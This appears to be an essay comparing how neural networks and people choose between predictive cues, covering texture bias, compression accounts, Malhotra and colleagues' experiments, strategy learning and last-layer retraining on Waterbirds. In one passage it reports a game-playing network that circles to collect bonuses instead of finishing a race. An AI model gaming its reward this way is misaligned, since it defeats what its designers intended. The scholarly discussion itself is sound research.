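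But a cue's validity alone does not determine how much a classifier uses it. At a validity of 0.75, classifiers on fixed features chose texture in 29 per cent of conflicts, while networks trained end to end chose it in 75 per cent. These figures are not directly comparable, because the first averages over seven sets of features, one of them raw pixels, and the second averages over two network designs.

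The difference may also reflect how well each group recognised objects. When texture was useless, the end-to-end networks named the object in only 31 per cent of conflicts. If their errors were evenly spread, such a guess favours its class over any other by about 4 to 1. A texture at 27 to 1 is much stronger evidence, so it was reasonable for these networks to follow it. For the classifiers on fixed features, the same calculation gives about 12 to 1, which is still weaker than the texture, yet they usually didn't follow it. This rough estimate suggests they relied on texture too little. However, it treats every guess as equally certain, and a classifier should trust the object more in images where it is easy to recognise.

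Park and colleagues also found that cue availability and network design affected how often networks chose texture. With texture validity held at 0.75, strengthening the texture overlay raised texture choice from 19 to 34 per cent among classifiers on fixed features. Stronger overlays also hid more of the object, so the availability of both cues changed. In an experiment with handwritten digits, two small networks of different designs received the same training with perfectly predictive textures. One then chose texture in 90 per cent of conflicts, and the other in 40 per cent.

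Early training with uninformative textures had no lasting benefit once the networks were trained on predictive ones. The end-to-end networks trained at a validity of 0.10 initially chose texture in 7 per cent of conflicts. After one pass through images in which texture was highly predictive, they chose it in 83 per cent, and after 48 passes they chose it in all of them. The switch fits the adaptive reading because texture had become more predictive than anything these networks could extract from the object. Park and colleagues conclude that engineers have to keep controlling the shortcut's validity whenever they train a network further.

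### Ease of extraction as a cost

People often have good reason to ignore a cue that takes effort to obtain. For example, a doctor may skip an expensive scan that would only slightly improve a diagnosis. If cues that are hard to extract place a similar burden on a network, it might be rational for the network to prefer an available cue to a more valid one.

Some models of human thinking link cue use to limited resources. *Meta-Learned Models of Cognition* (2023) describes a network with a restricted number of hidden units that was trained on many inference problems. When the ranking of the cues was available, the network learned to decide by one cue. When only the direction of each cue was available, it weighted the cues equally, and when neither was available, it used weighted combinations. *A Unified Theory of Dual-Process Control* (2022) uses a similar task with an agent of limited capacity,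 and lowers the penalty for departing from default behaviour to reduce the relative penalty for weighing all the cues. *Where Do Heuristics Come From?* (Binz and Endres, 2019) also proposes that people learn approximations suited to their limited resources, and connects this idea to data compression.

Compression provides a common unit for the cost of a rule and the value of its predictions. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, suppose that a learner wants to record the training labels in as few bits as possible. It must write down its rule, then write down whatever the rule fails to predict. Leaving out the part that is the same for every rule, the expected length is

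total cost = L + N × D

Here L is the length of the rule, N is the number of examples, and D is the average number of extra bits needed per example because the rule is imperfect. Suppose a shortcut takes 1,000 bits to describe and needs 0.25 extra bits per example, while the intended rule takes 5,000 bits and needs 0.05. The shortcut gives the shorter total description until N exceeds 4,000 / 0.20, or 20,000 examples, after which the intended rule does.

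Marty and colleagues tested the theory on digits with misleading colours and small watermarks, and report that networks changed cues as it predicts. The theory also implies that more data is not always safer. The watermarks were highly predictive but took many bits to memorise, so networks should learn them only when examples are plentiful, and then fail in a setting with different watermarks.

Paren (2026), in *Sometimes less is more*, also found that more examples can help networks favor a difficult cue. His cues are hidden parity rules. The network sees a string of bits, and the answer depends on whether the number of ones among certain bits is odd or even. A longer string makes the rule harder to find without changing its validity. One cue had 8 bits and a validity of 0.85, while the other had between 6 and 12 bits and a validity between 0.5 and 1.0. Paren tested simple layered networks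 and Transformers, the design behind most language models. With 80,000 or more examples, both types learned to use the best cue in every case.

Networks did not always rely on the most predictive cue. When Paren combined five easy cues of validity 0.6 with one perfect cue, networks trained on 8,000 examples generally failed to use the perfect cue if it had 10 or more bits. They still got almost every training example right, presumably by memorising many of them. A constant supply of new examples helped the simple networks but often made the Transformers perform worse, because more varied data slowed their learning. The Transformers had about 35 times as many parameters and different training settings, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of architecture.

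Description length in bits does not easily explain Hermann and colleagues' results with magnified cues. If both cues are binary, with validities of 0.90 and 0.85, using the better one shortens the description of the labels by about 0.14 bits per example, or about 450 bits over 3,200 examples. Undoing a 64-fold difference in scale adds only the roughly 6 bits needed to write down the number 64, so by the ordinary count the core cue gives a much shorter total description. Marty and colleagues allow a rule's length to depend on the learner, so the rule could be longer for a network that has trouble with small numbers. But someone would have to measure that length separately from the network's choice of cue.

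The argument that networks use cues rationally becomes circular if a cue counts as easy to use only because it is highly available. Hermann and colleagues define availability as whatever makes a model use a cue more than statistics alone would predict, so every departure from the ideal weights would be rational by definition. The number of parameters a cue requires and the number of pixels it covers are better measures, because researchers can determine them before they see which cue a network prefers. These two measures can disagree, since magnifying a cue makes it cover more pixels but doesn't reduce the number of parameters needed to use it.

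A frugal rule also saves a person effort on every decision, because they look up fewer cues, whereas any saving for an ordinary image classifier comes during training. If training time and examples are scarce, learning the easy cue first may be the best use of them. But a hospital that will use a classifier on thousands of patients would gladly pay for a longer training run, so saving money on training is a poor reason for it to accept a worse cue.

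## Whether people pick the same cues from the same evidence

Networks tend to use cues that are easy to extract, sometimes over cues that predict the answer better. People behaved differently from most networks in two of the comparisons described earlier. They kept more of their accuracy when photographs lost their local shape, and on HANS they did about as well where word overlap was misleading as where it helped. But the people had years of experience seeing and reading, while the networks had learned from particular datasets. To find out whether people and networks choose different cues from the same evidence, researchers have to teach both a new task with the same examples.

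### Shape against a second cue

Malhotra, Dujmović and Bowers (2022), in *Feature blindness*, tested this with five invented categories of object. Each picture contained 30 to 55 coloured patches grouped into five straight segments, and the arrangement of the segments gave each category its own shape. A second cue also identified the category. In one experiment it was a patch of a particular colour in a particular place. In the others it was the colour of one segment, the average size of the patches, or the colour of the whole figure.

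The researchers recruited 25 people online for each version of each experiment. Participants saw each of 300 training pictures for one second, chose its category and learned whether they were right. After every 60 pictures, they took a test without feedback, in which the researchers separated the two cues. The pattern of scores indicated which cue a learner used.

| Learner uses | Cues agree | Cues conflict | Shape only | Second cue only |
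|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shape | high | high | high | low |
| Second cue | high | low | low | high |
| Both | high | medium | high | high |

An answer counts as correct if it matches the shape, except in the last column, where it has to match the second cue. Guessing would score 20 per cent.

Malhotra and colleagues mainly used ResNet-50 networks already trained to classify ImageNet photographs, which they trained further on 2,000 of the new pictures. They got the same pattern of results with two other network designs. They also built an ideal learner, a statistical model that starts with no preference for any cue and counts how often each feature appears with each category. When every training picture contained both cues, the ideal learner used both.

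The networks learned something about shape in three of the four experiments, but relied mainly on the second cue. When the second cue was patch location, segment colour or patch size, people relied on shape instead, and they scored 20 to 24 per cent, no better than guessing, when only the second cue was available. Poor eyesight does not explain this, because in a pilot study, people who had to remember one patch's position and find it again in another picture typically missed its centre by only a quarter of a patch's width.

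The colour of the whole figure was an exception. Individual scores fell into two groups, with 12 people relying mainly on shape and 13 mainly on colour, so the average made it seem that people used both.

### A cue that is sometimes missing

In a second version of each experiment, one training picture in five had its segments scattered at random, so it had no recognisable shape. The second cue was still present in every picture. Malhotra and colleagues describe the second cue as more predictive, which is true across all the training pictures. But shape never indicated the wrong category. Both cues therefore had a validity of 1.00 by the measure that Gigerenzer and Goldstein used for German cities, although shape was available in fewer pictures.

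Someone who used only shape, and guessed when there was none, could be right on this share of the training pictures:

0.80 + 0.20 × 0.20 = 0.84

Someone who used the second cue could get all of them right. So could someone using take-the-best, by turning to the second cue whenever shape was missing.

When the second cue was patch location, segment colour or patch size, people again relied on shape. They did not learn the second cue even as a backup, scoring 18 to 24 per cent when only that cue was available. When the second cue was the colour of the whole figure, 18 of the 25 people relied on colour, compared with 13 in the first version. The adaptive reading would predict a change in this direction, but with so few people it could easily be due to chance.

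The networks changed much more. They now relied almost entirely on the second cue, and in most experiments they did little better than guessing when only shape was available. This also fits the adaptive reading, but such a large change is hard to justify because shape was still a perfect guide wherever it appeared. The ideal learner continued to use both cues, while people and networks each neglected a different one.

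Neither the people nor the networks seemed to try one cue and then the other. In the tests during training, people's scores followed shape from early on and the networks' scores followed the second cue, and no participant switched cues.

In these experiments, the feedback never gave people a reason to distrust shape. The experiments would have tested cue validity better if some pictures, say one in five, had carried the shape of the wrong category. Shape would then have had a validity of 0.80, and people who relied on it would have learned from the feedback that it could mislead them.

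### Pictures without a shape

People might have ignored the second cue only because they could use shape instead. Malhotra and colleagues therefore ran an experiment in which no picture had a consistent shape. Four groups of ten people each saw 500 training pictures, with a different cue for each group.

| Second cue | People's use of it when shape was also available | People's accuracy when it was the only cue |
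|---|---|---|
| Location of one patch | none | 17% |
| Colour of one segment | none | 21% |
| Average size of patches | none | 52% |
| Colour of the whole figure | about half relied on it | 99% |

The networks learned all four cues and scored highly on each. People learned whole-figure colour quickly and patch size with difficulty, but did not learn the other two.

Perhaps the participants never thought to look at single patches or segments. In a further experiment, the researchers told new participants what kind of cue to look for and highlighted it in two examples. They also showed each picture for three seconds and offered more money. The new participants still did no better than guessing on patch location and segment colour. These pictures had no shape either, so the experiment does not show whether people would abandon shape if told about a cue that worked more often.

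Malhotra and colleagues suggest that people look for cues that take little mental effort and carry over to new cases. To learn segment colour, for example, a person might have to remember all five colours in a picture and compare them with those in earlier pictures from the same category, which could be more than people can hold in mind. A network does not have this difficulty because it processes every part of the picture each time and stores what it learns in its weights.

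On this account, cue availability matters for both people and networks, but a cue available to one may not be available to the other. The account would also explain the exception for whole-figure colour, a cue that people could learn easily and that about half of them chose over shape. Ignoring other cues also saved the participants effort on every picture, but it does not save an ordinary image classifier any effort.

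### Two signals about one quantity

People sometimes combine several sources of information, which cognitive scientists call cue combination. Malhotra and colleagues acknowledge evidence that people carry out some form of statistical optimisation when they learn language, find their way, control their movements and perceive objects.

Sight and touch can illustrate what the best combination would be. Suppose a woman judges the width of a block by looking at it and feeling it. If neither sense is biased and their errors are independent, she will make the smallest average squared error by taking a weighted average of the two estimates, with this weight on sight:

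w = (1/σ²ₛ) / (1/σ²ₛ + 1/σ²ₜ)

Here σₛ and σₜ are the typical errors of sight and touch, and touch gets the remaining weight, 1 − w. If sight is typically off by 1 millimetre and touch by 2, sight should get a weight of 0.8. The combined estimate will typically be off by about 0.9 millimetres, less than with either sense alone. If poor light raises the error of sight to 4 millimetres, its weight should fall to 0.2.

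A person who weighs her senses like this could still fail to learn segment colour. When she judges width, she already knows that both sensations are informative and only has to allow for how noisy each one is. In the task with invented objects, she has to discover which features matter and learn what each value means. Good cue combination in perception therefore would not show that people choose cues by their validity when they learn new categories.

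### Human and animal shortcuts

People and animals also take shortcuts. Geirhos and colleagues give the example of two students, Alice and Bob. Alice has spent weeks trying to understand Hannibal's campaigns, while Bob has learned the book chapter by rote. The exam asks how many elephants Hannibal had, with three numbers to choose from, and Bob does better. Educational researchers call his approach surface learning, which helps on typical multiple-choice exams but usually fails on essay questions. Bob has little reason to change his method as long as his grades are good.

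The story of the rats that smelled the paint in their maze illustrates unintended cue learning well, but it is much weaker evidence than the tests Pfungst recorded with Clever Hans. Geirhos and colleagues attribute the story to a personal communication from Nicholas Rawlins in the early 1990s, which he confirmed by email in 2019. They cite no published experiment, so readers cannot check how many rats took part or how the experimenters controlled for smell.

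Geirhos and colleagues conclude from such cases that researchers should not credit a network with a high-level ability if shortcut learning can adequately explain its behaviour. They adapt this rule from Morgan's Canon, a principle in animal psychology. Buckner (2021), in *Black Boxes or Unflattering Mirrors?*, argues that critics of deep learning are less careful about people. He uses "anthropofabulation" for the mistake of judging animals or machines against an exaggerated idea of human ability.

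One of Buckner's examples concerns programs that exploit a game's scoring. A network trained on a boat-racing game learned to circle endlessly, collecting bonuses without finishing the race. Human players do similar things. In Fallout 4, players could gain experience points by building and dismantling tens of thousands of copper statues of a baseball player, for twelve hours at a stretch. Observers blame the game's design and expect the programmers to fix it, rather than concluding that these players have misunderstood games. Buckner recommends treating networks the same way, much as Fabi and Hagendorff blame experimenters for shortcuts.

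His comparison is evidence against the view that only machines exploit unintended cues, but it is weaker evidence about whether people and networks would exploit the same ones. Bob and the statue builders knew what their teachers and game designers wanted, and took the easier route to a reward. The participants in the experiments with coloured patches also wanted to do well, but could not learn cues that the networks learned easily.

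Anthropofabulation does not explain that difference either, because the experimental results are not flattering to people. A critic who judged the participants the way critics often judge networks would say they had failed to learn a visible and perfectly valid cue, even after someone had pointed it out. The participants seem to have been limited by their thinking rather than their eyesight.

Buckner also objects to the usual way of counting experience. People take in roughly 10 to 12 images a second, so ten minutes with a new toy gives a baby at least 6,000 images from various angles. The brain may also replay these experiences during sleep, so Buckner counts the ten minutes as tens of thousands of training examples. By the same count, an adult who spent five minutes looking at 300 pictures would take in at least 3,000 images, but most would be repeats because the pictures did not move.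 The networks trained on 2,000 different pictures until they stopped improving. They had seen more of the invented objects than the people had, but far less of everything else.

### Fair tests

In *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, Firestone proposes ways to make such comparisons fairer. He borrows the distinction between competence (what a creature knows) and performance (what it does) from linguistics and developmental psychology. For example, babies drop their toys as if they knew nothing about gravity, but they stare longer at an object that appears to float than at one resting on a surface. They seem to expect unsupported objects to fall, and may drop their toys only because they have poor control of their hands.

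Firestone recommends placing human limits on machines, placing machine limits on people, and adapting the task to each where necessary. In one experiment he describes, researchers made adversarial images for networks that received their input through a model of the human retina. To make these networks call a cat a dog, the researchers had to change the image in ways people could see, and people who glimpsed the altered cat also tended to call it a dog. Part of the apparent difference between human and machine vision therefore came from the eye.

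The experiments with coloured patches meet some of Firestone's conditions. People and networks chose from the same five categories, and the patches were large enough for people to see. In control experiments with patch location and segment colour, people still relied on shape when Malhotra and colleagues cut the viewing time to a tenth of a second. This left little time for deliberate reasoning, which made the task more like a network's. The range of second cues also helps adapt the task, since it shows that people can use a cue other than shape if that cue suits them.

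But the researchers did not limit the networks' memory or practice to human levels. They could have trained a network on 300 pictures, shown once each, and restricted how much information it could carry from one picture to the next. If that network ignored segment colour, as people did, the difference between people and ordinary networks would lie in their resources. If it still preferred segment colour to shape, a more fundamental difference would be more likely. Malhotra and colleagues accept that they did not control for everything, but they doubt that any set of conditions would make people behave like these networks.

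Firestone expects some differences between people and networks to remain even in a fair test. His example is judging whether two shapes are the same, which people find trivial and which ducklings, pigeons and insects can also do in some form. Nine convolutional networks did little better than guessing at such problems. People learned one of the problems from six examples, but the best network was still not clearly above chance after a million examples. Neither the networks' visual acuity nor the answers they could choose from could explain the failure, and this is the kind of evidence Firestone asks for. The results come from particular 2018 designs, however, so they are weak evidence about newer systems.

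He counts the preference for texture over shape among the differences that may be superficial. He argues that networks can classify by shape but ordinary training never required it, and he cites Geirhos and colleagues' experiment with repainted photographs as evidence. This leaves open whether a network that has learned to prefer shape would keep that preference when it learned something new, as people seem to do.

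### A lifetime of shapes

A defender of the adaptive reading can reply that the participants came to the experiment after a lifetime among cups, dogs and chairs. Shape is a good guide to what such objects are, while an isolated spot of colour is usually dirt, decoration or a trick of the light. Ignoring the coloured patch may therefore have been a poor strategy in the experiment but a good one in everyday life. Some longitudinal studies also suggest that very young children can acquire a preference for shape through intensive teaching of new categories.

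The formula behind Malhotra and colleagues' ideal learner can show how past experience might have this effect. To estimate how likely a particular colour is at a given place in pictures of one category, the model calculates

p = (N + a) / (T + 20a)

N is the number of pictures of that category with that colour there, T is the total number of pictures of the category, and 20 is the number of possible colours. The constant a is the strength of the initial assumption that all colours are equally likely, and Malhotra and colleagues set it to 1. After 60 pictures with the same colour in the same place, p rises from 0.05 to 61/80, or 0.76. If a lifetime of seeing irrelevant spots had raised a to 1,000, p would reach only 1,060/20,060, or 0.053. A learner with this stronger assumption would make almost no use of the patch, even if it updated correctly on every picture.

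This explains well why people might overlook the patch when shape is also available. It is less convincing for the experiment in which the researchers told people what to look for. A reasonable learner would drop the old assumption when told that it did not apply, yet people still could not learn patch location or segment colour. Limited memory explains that result better. The choice of whole-figure colour also counts against the reply. Cups and chairs come in many colours, so a lifetime of seeing them should teach people to rely on shape, but half the participants chose colour. Ease of learning may therefore have mattered more than past validity.

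The defender can include limited memory in the account, since computing capacity is one blade of Simon's scissors. On that view, people with limited memory were sensible to rely on an easy cue that had served them well before. But someone could then explain almost any choice of cue by adjusting either how valid the cue has been in people's lives or how hard it is to learn, so the account needs separate measurements of both.

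To approximate a person's lifelong experience with shapes, Malhotra and colleagues took a ResNet-50 that had learned to prefer shape from repainted photographs and trained it on the invented objects. It used shape more than the standard network did when both cues were always present. But when shape was missing from one picture in five, it switched to the second cue, even when the researchers froze all but the last of its 50 layers. They conclude that networks like this may show how people acquire a preference for shape, but not why they keep it. Park and colleagues' networks lost the benefit of their early training in a similar way.

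Freezing the layers may not have preserved the preference, though. The last layer sets how much each feature counts towards each category, and the researchers had to replace it because the new task had different categories. The frozen layers still supplied information about shape, but evidently also about the second cue, and nothing made the new layer weight one more heavily than the other. To imitate human experience more closely, researchers could train a network on a long series of different tasks in which shape was dependable, so that it could learn how to approach the next task. They would then train it on only a few hundred pictures of the invented objects.

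To tell whether people's preference for a cue is learned or built in, an experimenter would have to change their experience. One group could spend several weeks learning hundreds of sets of new objects in which the colour of the whole figure always identified the category and shape never did. Another group would practise with the cues reversed. Both would then learn a final set in which either cue worked. The two cues should be equally easy to learn when each appears alone, so that a difference in effort could not explain the result. If the preference is learned, the first group should choose colour more often than the second, and the gap should grow with practice. Practice should have little effect if the preference is built in.

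A positive result would be easier to interpret than a negative one, because several weeks might be too short to change a preference learned over a lifetime, just as 60 pictures were too few to overcome the strong assumption in the formula. Experimenters could avoid this problem by raising animals from birth in surroundings where colour was a better guide than shape, but the results might not apply to people.

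## What happens when a cue stops working

People who have relied on a cue for years may be slow to give it up when it stops working. Psychologists have studied this on a smaller scale by letting people settle into a way of deciding and then changing the payoffs. Heuristics are appealing partly because people can supposedly switch between them when conditions change, whereas an ordinary image classifier keeps the rule it learned in training.

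### Choosing a heuristic

Gigerenzer and his colleagues describe the mind as an adaptive toolbox, a collection of heuristics, each suited to particular tasks. The metaphor doesn't explain how people know which tool to use. An older theory holds that they compare the likely accuracy of each strategy with the effort it takes. But people would need a strategy for making that comparison, and another for choosing that strategy.

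Rieskamp and Otto (2006), in *SSL*, propose that people learn from payoffs instead. In their theory, every strategy i has a strength q(i), and the probability of using it is its share of the total:

p(i) = q(i) / (sum of q over all strategies)

After each decision, the strategy that the person used gains whatever it earned, while the others stay the same:

new q(i) = old q(i) + payoff

Suppose a correct answer earns 7 pence, and a woman starts with a strength of 105 for weighing all the cues and 21 for take-the-best. She will weigh all the cues about 83 per cent of the time. Take-the-best would have to succeed 12 times to reach the same strength, even if weighing the cues earned nothing in the meantime.

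Rieskamp (2008), in *The importance of learning when making inferences*, applied the theory to an experiment by Newell, Weston and Shanks in which 24 participants guessed which of two companies' shares would do better. They could buy up to six cues for a penny each, and a correct answer earned 7 pence. Buying every cue left a profit of 1 penny at most, while guessing without any cues earned 3.5 pence on average. Participants could have worked this out before they started, but at first a weighted sum of the cues predicted their choices better than take-the-best did. By the end, take-the-best predicted them better, which suggests that participants learned from the payoffs instead of calculating in advance.

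This theory gives each strategy one strength across all kinds of problem. It can therefore explain how someone settles on one strategy for a long run of similar problems, but not how she picks a different one for the next problem. *When to use which heuristic* similarly credits the theory with explaining how people adapt when all the problems are of the same type, but offers a different account of how people choose strategies.

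People who are new to a task seem to adapt to it. Bröder and Newell (2008), in *Challenging some common beliefs*, compared 11 experimental conditions in which take-the-best had a higher or lower payoff than weighing the cues. People used take-the-best more when its relative payoff was higher, with a correlation of 0.83. Bröder and Newell add that people may be using a single strategy rather than switching between two. If they always gathered evidence until they had enough, and adjusted how much they required to suit the task, they would make much the same choices.

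### Routines that outlast their payoffs

In 2006, Bröder and Schiffer reported an experiment on how people respond when payoffs change partway through a task. Participants made 160 choices among the shares of three companies, with four cues for each company. Each cue they looked up reduced their gain by 4 per cent, so looking up all of them cost 48 per cent. For some participants take-the-best earned more, and for others weighing the cues did, even after the cost of looking them up. After 80 choices, the researchers switched half the participants to the other payoffs, and gave half of those a hint that something had changed.

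Rieskamp reanalysed the results by checking which of the two strategies better predicted each person's choices. The table shows the share of people who used the better-paying strategy.

| Better-paying strategy | First 80 choices | Last 80, same payoffs as before | Last 80, after a switch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take-the-best | 79% | 77% | 65% |
| Weighing the cues | 58% | 70% | 27% |

When weighing the cues earned more, 58 per cent of newcomers to the task weighed them, but only 27 per cent of people who were already used to payoffs favouring take-the-best did. According to Bröder and Newell, a hint made little difference, and participants kept their old routines even when they moved to a similar task.

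The two analyses differ on which routine is harder to give up. In Rieskamp's analysis, most people changed successfully to take-the-best. Bröder and Schiffer considered several more ways of weighing cues, so they classified fewer people as using take-the-best and found no such change. In their results, people who had learned to weigh the cues were, if anything, less likely to change strategy. Both analyses also assign each person one strategy for all 80 choices, so they don't show who changed late. But among people who had started with take-the-best, that strategy still predicted choices better than weighing did in every block of 20 after the switch.

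The updating rule explains this inertia. Suppose take-the-best has built up a strength of 900 and weighing the cues has 100, so a person uses take-the-best nine times out of ten. The payoffs then change, so that take-the-best earns 5 per use and weighing earns 10. Take-the-best still gains an average of 4.5 per decision, while weighing gains only 1, because the person seldom tries it and so has little chance to learn that it is better. After one decision, the probability of weighing the cues rises from 10 per cent to about 10.04 per cent on average.

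Real people changed faster than this. With the strengths that Rieskamp estimated, the theory would have needed about 100 more choices before it favoured weighing the cues. He therefore tried a version with forgetting:

new q(i) = (1 − φ) × old q(i) + payoff

The average estimate of φ was 0.07, so a payoff loses about half its influence after ten decisions. This version followed the gradual change better, but it did not predict individual choices more accurately. After a penalty for its extra parameter, it was the better model for only 30 of the 120 participants.

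Other experiments suggest that whether people abandon a routine depends a good deal on the conditions. Betsch, Brinkmann and colleagues (1998), in *When prior knowledge overrules new evidence*, taught people a routine and changed the payoffs a week later. With plenty of time, people followed the new payoffs almost perfectly, but under greater time pressure they were more likely to return to the routine. In *Has The World Changed?*, people who chose repeatedly among four decks of cards tended to keep their routine despite bad results, but this tendency was weaker when they played alongside another person who usually chose correctly.

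### Birds on the wrong background

Networks have faced a similar test with Waterbirds, a set of images of birds pasted onto water or land backgrounds. In 4,555 of the usual version's 4,795 training images, the background matches the bird, so going by the background gives the right answer 95 per cent of the time. The other 240 images show birds on the wrong background, and the rarest of the four combinations of bird and background has only 56 images. Researchers usually report worst-group accuracy, which is a network's accuracy on the combination it handles worst.

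Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, wanted to know whether a network that relies on the background has also learned to recognise the birds. The layers of an image classifier turn a picture x into a list of features h₁(x), h₂(x) and so on, and the last layer adds them up with weights:

score = w₁h₁(x) + w₂h₂(x) + … + b

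Their method changes only this last step. They first train a network on all the training images in the ordinary way, then discard the last layer and freeze the rest, so every picture still produces the same features. From images kept out of training, they assemble a small balanced set by taking every picture of the rarest combination of bird and background and an equal number of each of the others, so that the background does not predict the kind of bird. They then fit new last-layer weights to this set, with a penalty on weight size that pushes the weights of unhelpful features to zero. They do this ten times with different balanced samples and average the results.

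They tried it on four collections. CelebA contains pictures of celebrities' faces. The task is to recognise blond hair, and gender is the misleading cue because only 1 per cent of the pictures show blond men. In MNLI, the collection of sentence pairs that McCoy and colleagues used, the misleading cue is negation words. In CivilComments, the task is to classify online comments as toxic or not, and some of the comments mention groups such as women or Muslims. The average accuracy in the table weights each group by its share of the training data.

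| Collection | Worst group, before | Worst group, after | Average, before | Average, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 74.9% | 92.9% | 98.1% | 94.2% |
| CelebA | 46.9% | 88.3% | 95.3% | 91.3% |
| MNLI | 65.9% | 74.7% | 82.8% | 82.1% |
| CivilComments | 55.6% | 70.1% | 92.1% | 87.2% |

Retraining the last layer always raised accuracy on the worst group and lowered average accuracy. On bird images with the same mix of groups as the training set, the original network was about four percentage points more accurate than the retrained one. The new layer had few training examples, which could explain some of the loss. But a rival method that trains the whole network, giving extra weight to the worst group, has similar results on Waterbirds, with 91.4 per cent accuracy for the worst group and 93.5 per cent on average. The original weights seem to have suited the training distribution better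 than either alternative, as the adaptive reading would predict.

In another experiment, Kirichenko and colleagues varied how often the scenery matched the bird in training, and tested the networks on ordinary images and on birds against a plain grey background.

| Training birds on matching scenery | Worst group, with scenery | Worst group, on grey |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 91.9% | 94.7% |
| 95% | 73.8% | 93.7% |
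| 100% | 38.4% | 94.0% |

As the background became a more valid cue in training, networks did worse when it was misleading, but they remained just as good at recognising birds on a grey background. So a network can extract the intended cue and still give answers that depend on how valid another cue was in training. Kirichenko and colleagues also found that the score for a picture is roughly the sum of a score for the bird and a score for the background. Suppose positive scores mean "water bird", and a duck contributes +3 but a forest contributes −4. The total is −1, so the network classifies the duck as a land bird. On a grey background, the duck's +3 is enough for the right answer. If retraining shrinks the forest's contribution from −4 to −1, the total becomes +2 and the network classifies the duck in the forest correctly.

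The result for networks that never saw a bird on the wrong scenery is less surprising than it looks, because they had all first trained on ImageNet, which contains many kinds of bird. Kirichenko and colleagues therefore ran a version without ImageNet training. Each image had a handwritten 0 or 1 on top and a harder picture underneath, which was the intended cue. When the top digit always agreed with the label in training, the networks relied on it and got every image in the worst group wrong. A new last layer could still recover the lower picture well if that picture showed another digit or an item of clothing. For cars and trucks, which are much harder to learn, this worked well only when the top digit had been misleading in at least 1 per cent of the training images.

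The method also has limited success with texture. Kirichenko and colleagues retrained the last layer of an ordinary ImageNet network on the photographs repainted in the style of paintings. The share of conflict images that it classified by shape rose from 21 to 34 per cent, compared with 81 per cent for a network trained entirely on repainted photographs. They conclude that the problem with misleading cues lies in how the last layer weights the features, not in the features themselves. That conclusion fits Waterbirds well, but most of the preference for texture must come from earlier layers.

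Retraining the last layer doesn't by itself favour the intended cue. In Malhotra and colleagues' experiment with frozen layers, it led the network away from shape. Retraining improved results on Waterbirds because the researchers knew that the background was misleading and chose the retraining pictures accordingly.

### Noticing and changing

A classifier usually has no means of noticing that its surroundings have changed. With two classes, it turns its score s into a probability:

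p = 1 / (1 + e^(−s))

A score of 3 gives a probability of 0.95, and a score of 6 gives 0.998. The probability depends on how strongly the features favour one class, not on how closely the picture resembles those in the training set. A network can therefore assign a high probability to a class even when the picture is unlike any in training, as when networks labelled yellow and black stripes a school bus with high confidence.

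When two cues conflict, a network's confidence may fall. The duck in the forest has a score of −1, so the network gives "land bird" a probability of only 0.73. If water contributes +4, a duck on water would score +7, and the network would be almost certain that it was a water bird. But if the forest contributed −8 instead of −4, the network would be 99 per cent confident in the wrong answer. Engineers can add a separate check for unusual pictures, but it might well miss this one, because ducks and forests are both familiar and only the combination is new.

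People can notice a change when their payoffs fall. But in Bröder and Schiffer's experiment, telling people about the change hardly helped, so noticing it was not the main obstacle. They also had to find a better strategy and use it often enough to see that it raised their payoffs.

A reserve cue helps only if something brings it into use. Take-the-best has a list of further cues, but if the first one starts to point to the wrong answer, the heuristic follows it and never reaches the others. A network trained on Waterbirds has a very good second cue in the bird itself. It always uses the bird and the background together, in a fixed proportion that it can't change by itself when the background becomes misleading. The network still has an advantage over Malhotra and colleagues' participants, who mostly had no second cue to fall back on.

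Whether people change cues without help depends on whether feedback counts as help. For the network, researchers had to find the problem with the background, label a balanced set of pictures and retrain it. Kirichenko and colleagues mention a later method that needs no balanced set. It retrains the last layer on examples held back from training and gives more weight to those with large errors, which on Waterbirds would tend to be birds on the wrong background. Someone still has to provide correct labels and run the procedure. But Bröder and Schiffer's participants had help too, because the experimenters showed them the payoffs after every choice. Without such feedback, people would also have little reason to change cues, as with a radiologist who never learned her patients' outcomes.

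Networks change cues readily while they keep receiving labelled examples. They may change too readily, since in Park and colleagues' experiments further training on pictures with a predictive texture quickly erased the benefit of earlier training. The contrast is therefore mainly between a person who still receives feedback and a classifier that engineers have stopped training. People may also change more usefully if they remember the old routine and can return to it, but the experiments with share prices do not test this because they had only one switch.

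Large language models narrow the gap because they can learn from examples in a prompt, without changing their weights. A user might include several labelled pairs of sentences in which the second sentence uses only words from the first but does not follow from it. These examples serve a similar purpose to the balanced set of bird pictures, and the user can supply them in a minute.

The number of examples needed to switch a model to a new rule should depend on how strongly it favours the old one. Suppose a model treats word overlap as 20 times more likely than grammar to be the rule the user wants, and gives either rule a 10 per cent chance of being wrong on each example. Each example that fits grammar but not overlap then favours grammar by 9 to 1, so after two of them an ideal learner would favour grammar by 81 to 20, or about 4 to 1. Twenty examples that fit both rules would not change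 the original odds. A real model may not weigh evidence this way, and would have to be tested on examples that contradict the rule it favours. The user also has to suspect which cue is misleading to choose useful examples, as Kirichenko and colleagues did.

### The difficulty of fitting a toolbox to an environment

Rieskamp and Otto's theory assumes that people already have a few strategies to choose from. In *Demons of Ecological Rationality*, Otworowska, Blokpoel and colleagues (2018) ask how people could have acquired a good set. Supporters of heuristics often object that classical theories of rationality demand impossible amounts of calculation. Otworowska and colleagues argue that the toolbox theory has the same problem, because it assumes that evolution, development or learning has fitted the toolbox to the environment.

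Rich, Blokpoel and colleagues (2019), in *Naturalism, tractability and the adaptive toolbox*, restate the argument and extend it. They treat an environment as a list of situations. In each one, some events are present and others absent, and some of the available actions are satisfactory. A heuristic is a short list of checks, each with an action attached, such as "if the person smiles, trust him", and a default action for when no check applies. A toolbox is a set of heuristics plus a similar list that decides which heuristic to use. Its ecological rationality is

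er = situations in which it picks a satisfactory action / all situations

The problem is to find a toolbox of limited size whose er reaches some minimum. With 10 actions and only 10 possible events, there are about 4.3 × 10⁴⁵ possible toolboxes. Otworowska and colleagues proved that this problem is NP-hard, which the number of toolboxes alone does not show, since some enormous sets can be searched efficiently. No known method is both reliable and fast on every case of an NP-hard problem, and most computer scientists believe none exists. For example, a method that needed 2ⁿ steps for a problem of size n would take about 37 million years at n = 60, at a thousand steps a second.

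The proof links toolboxes to a well-known NP-hard problem about networks of points. The problem is like deciding whether fire stations in k towns on a map could leave every other town next to a town with a station. Any problem of this kind can be rewritten as a toolbox problem, so a fast way to find toolboxes would also be a fast way to place the fire stations.

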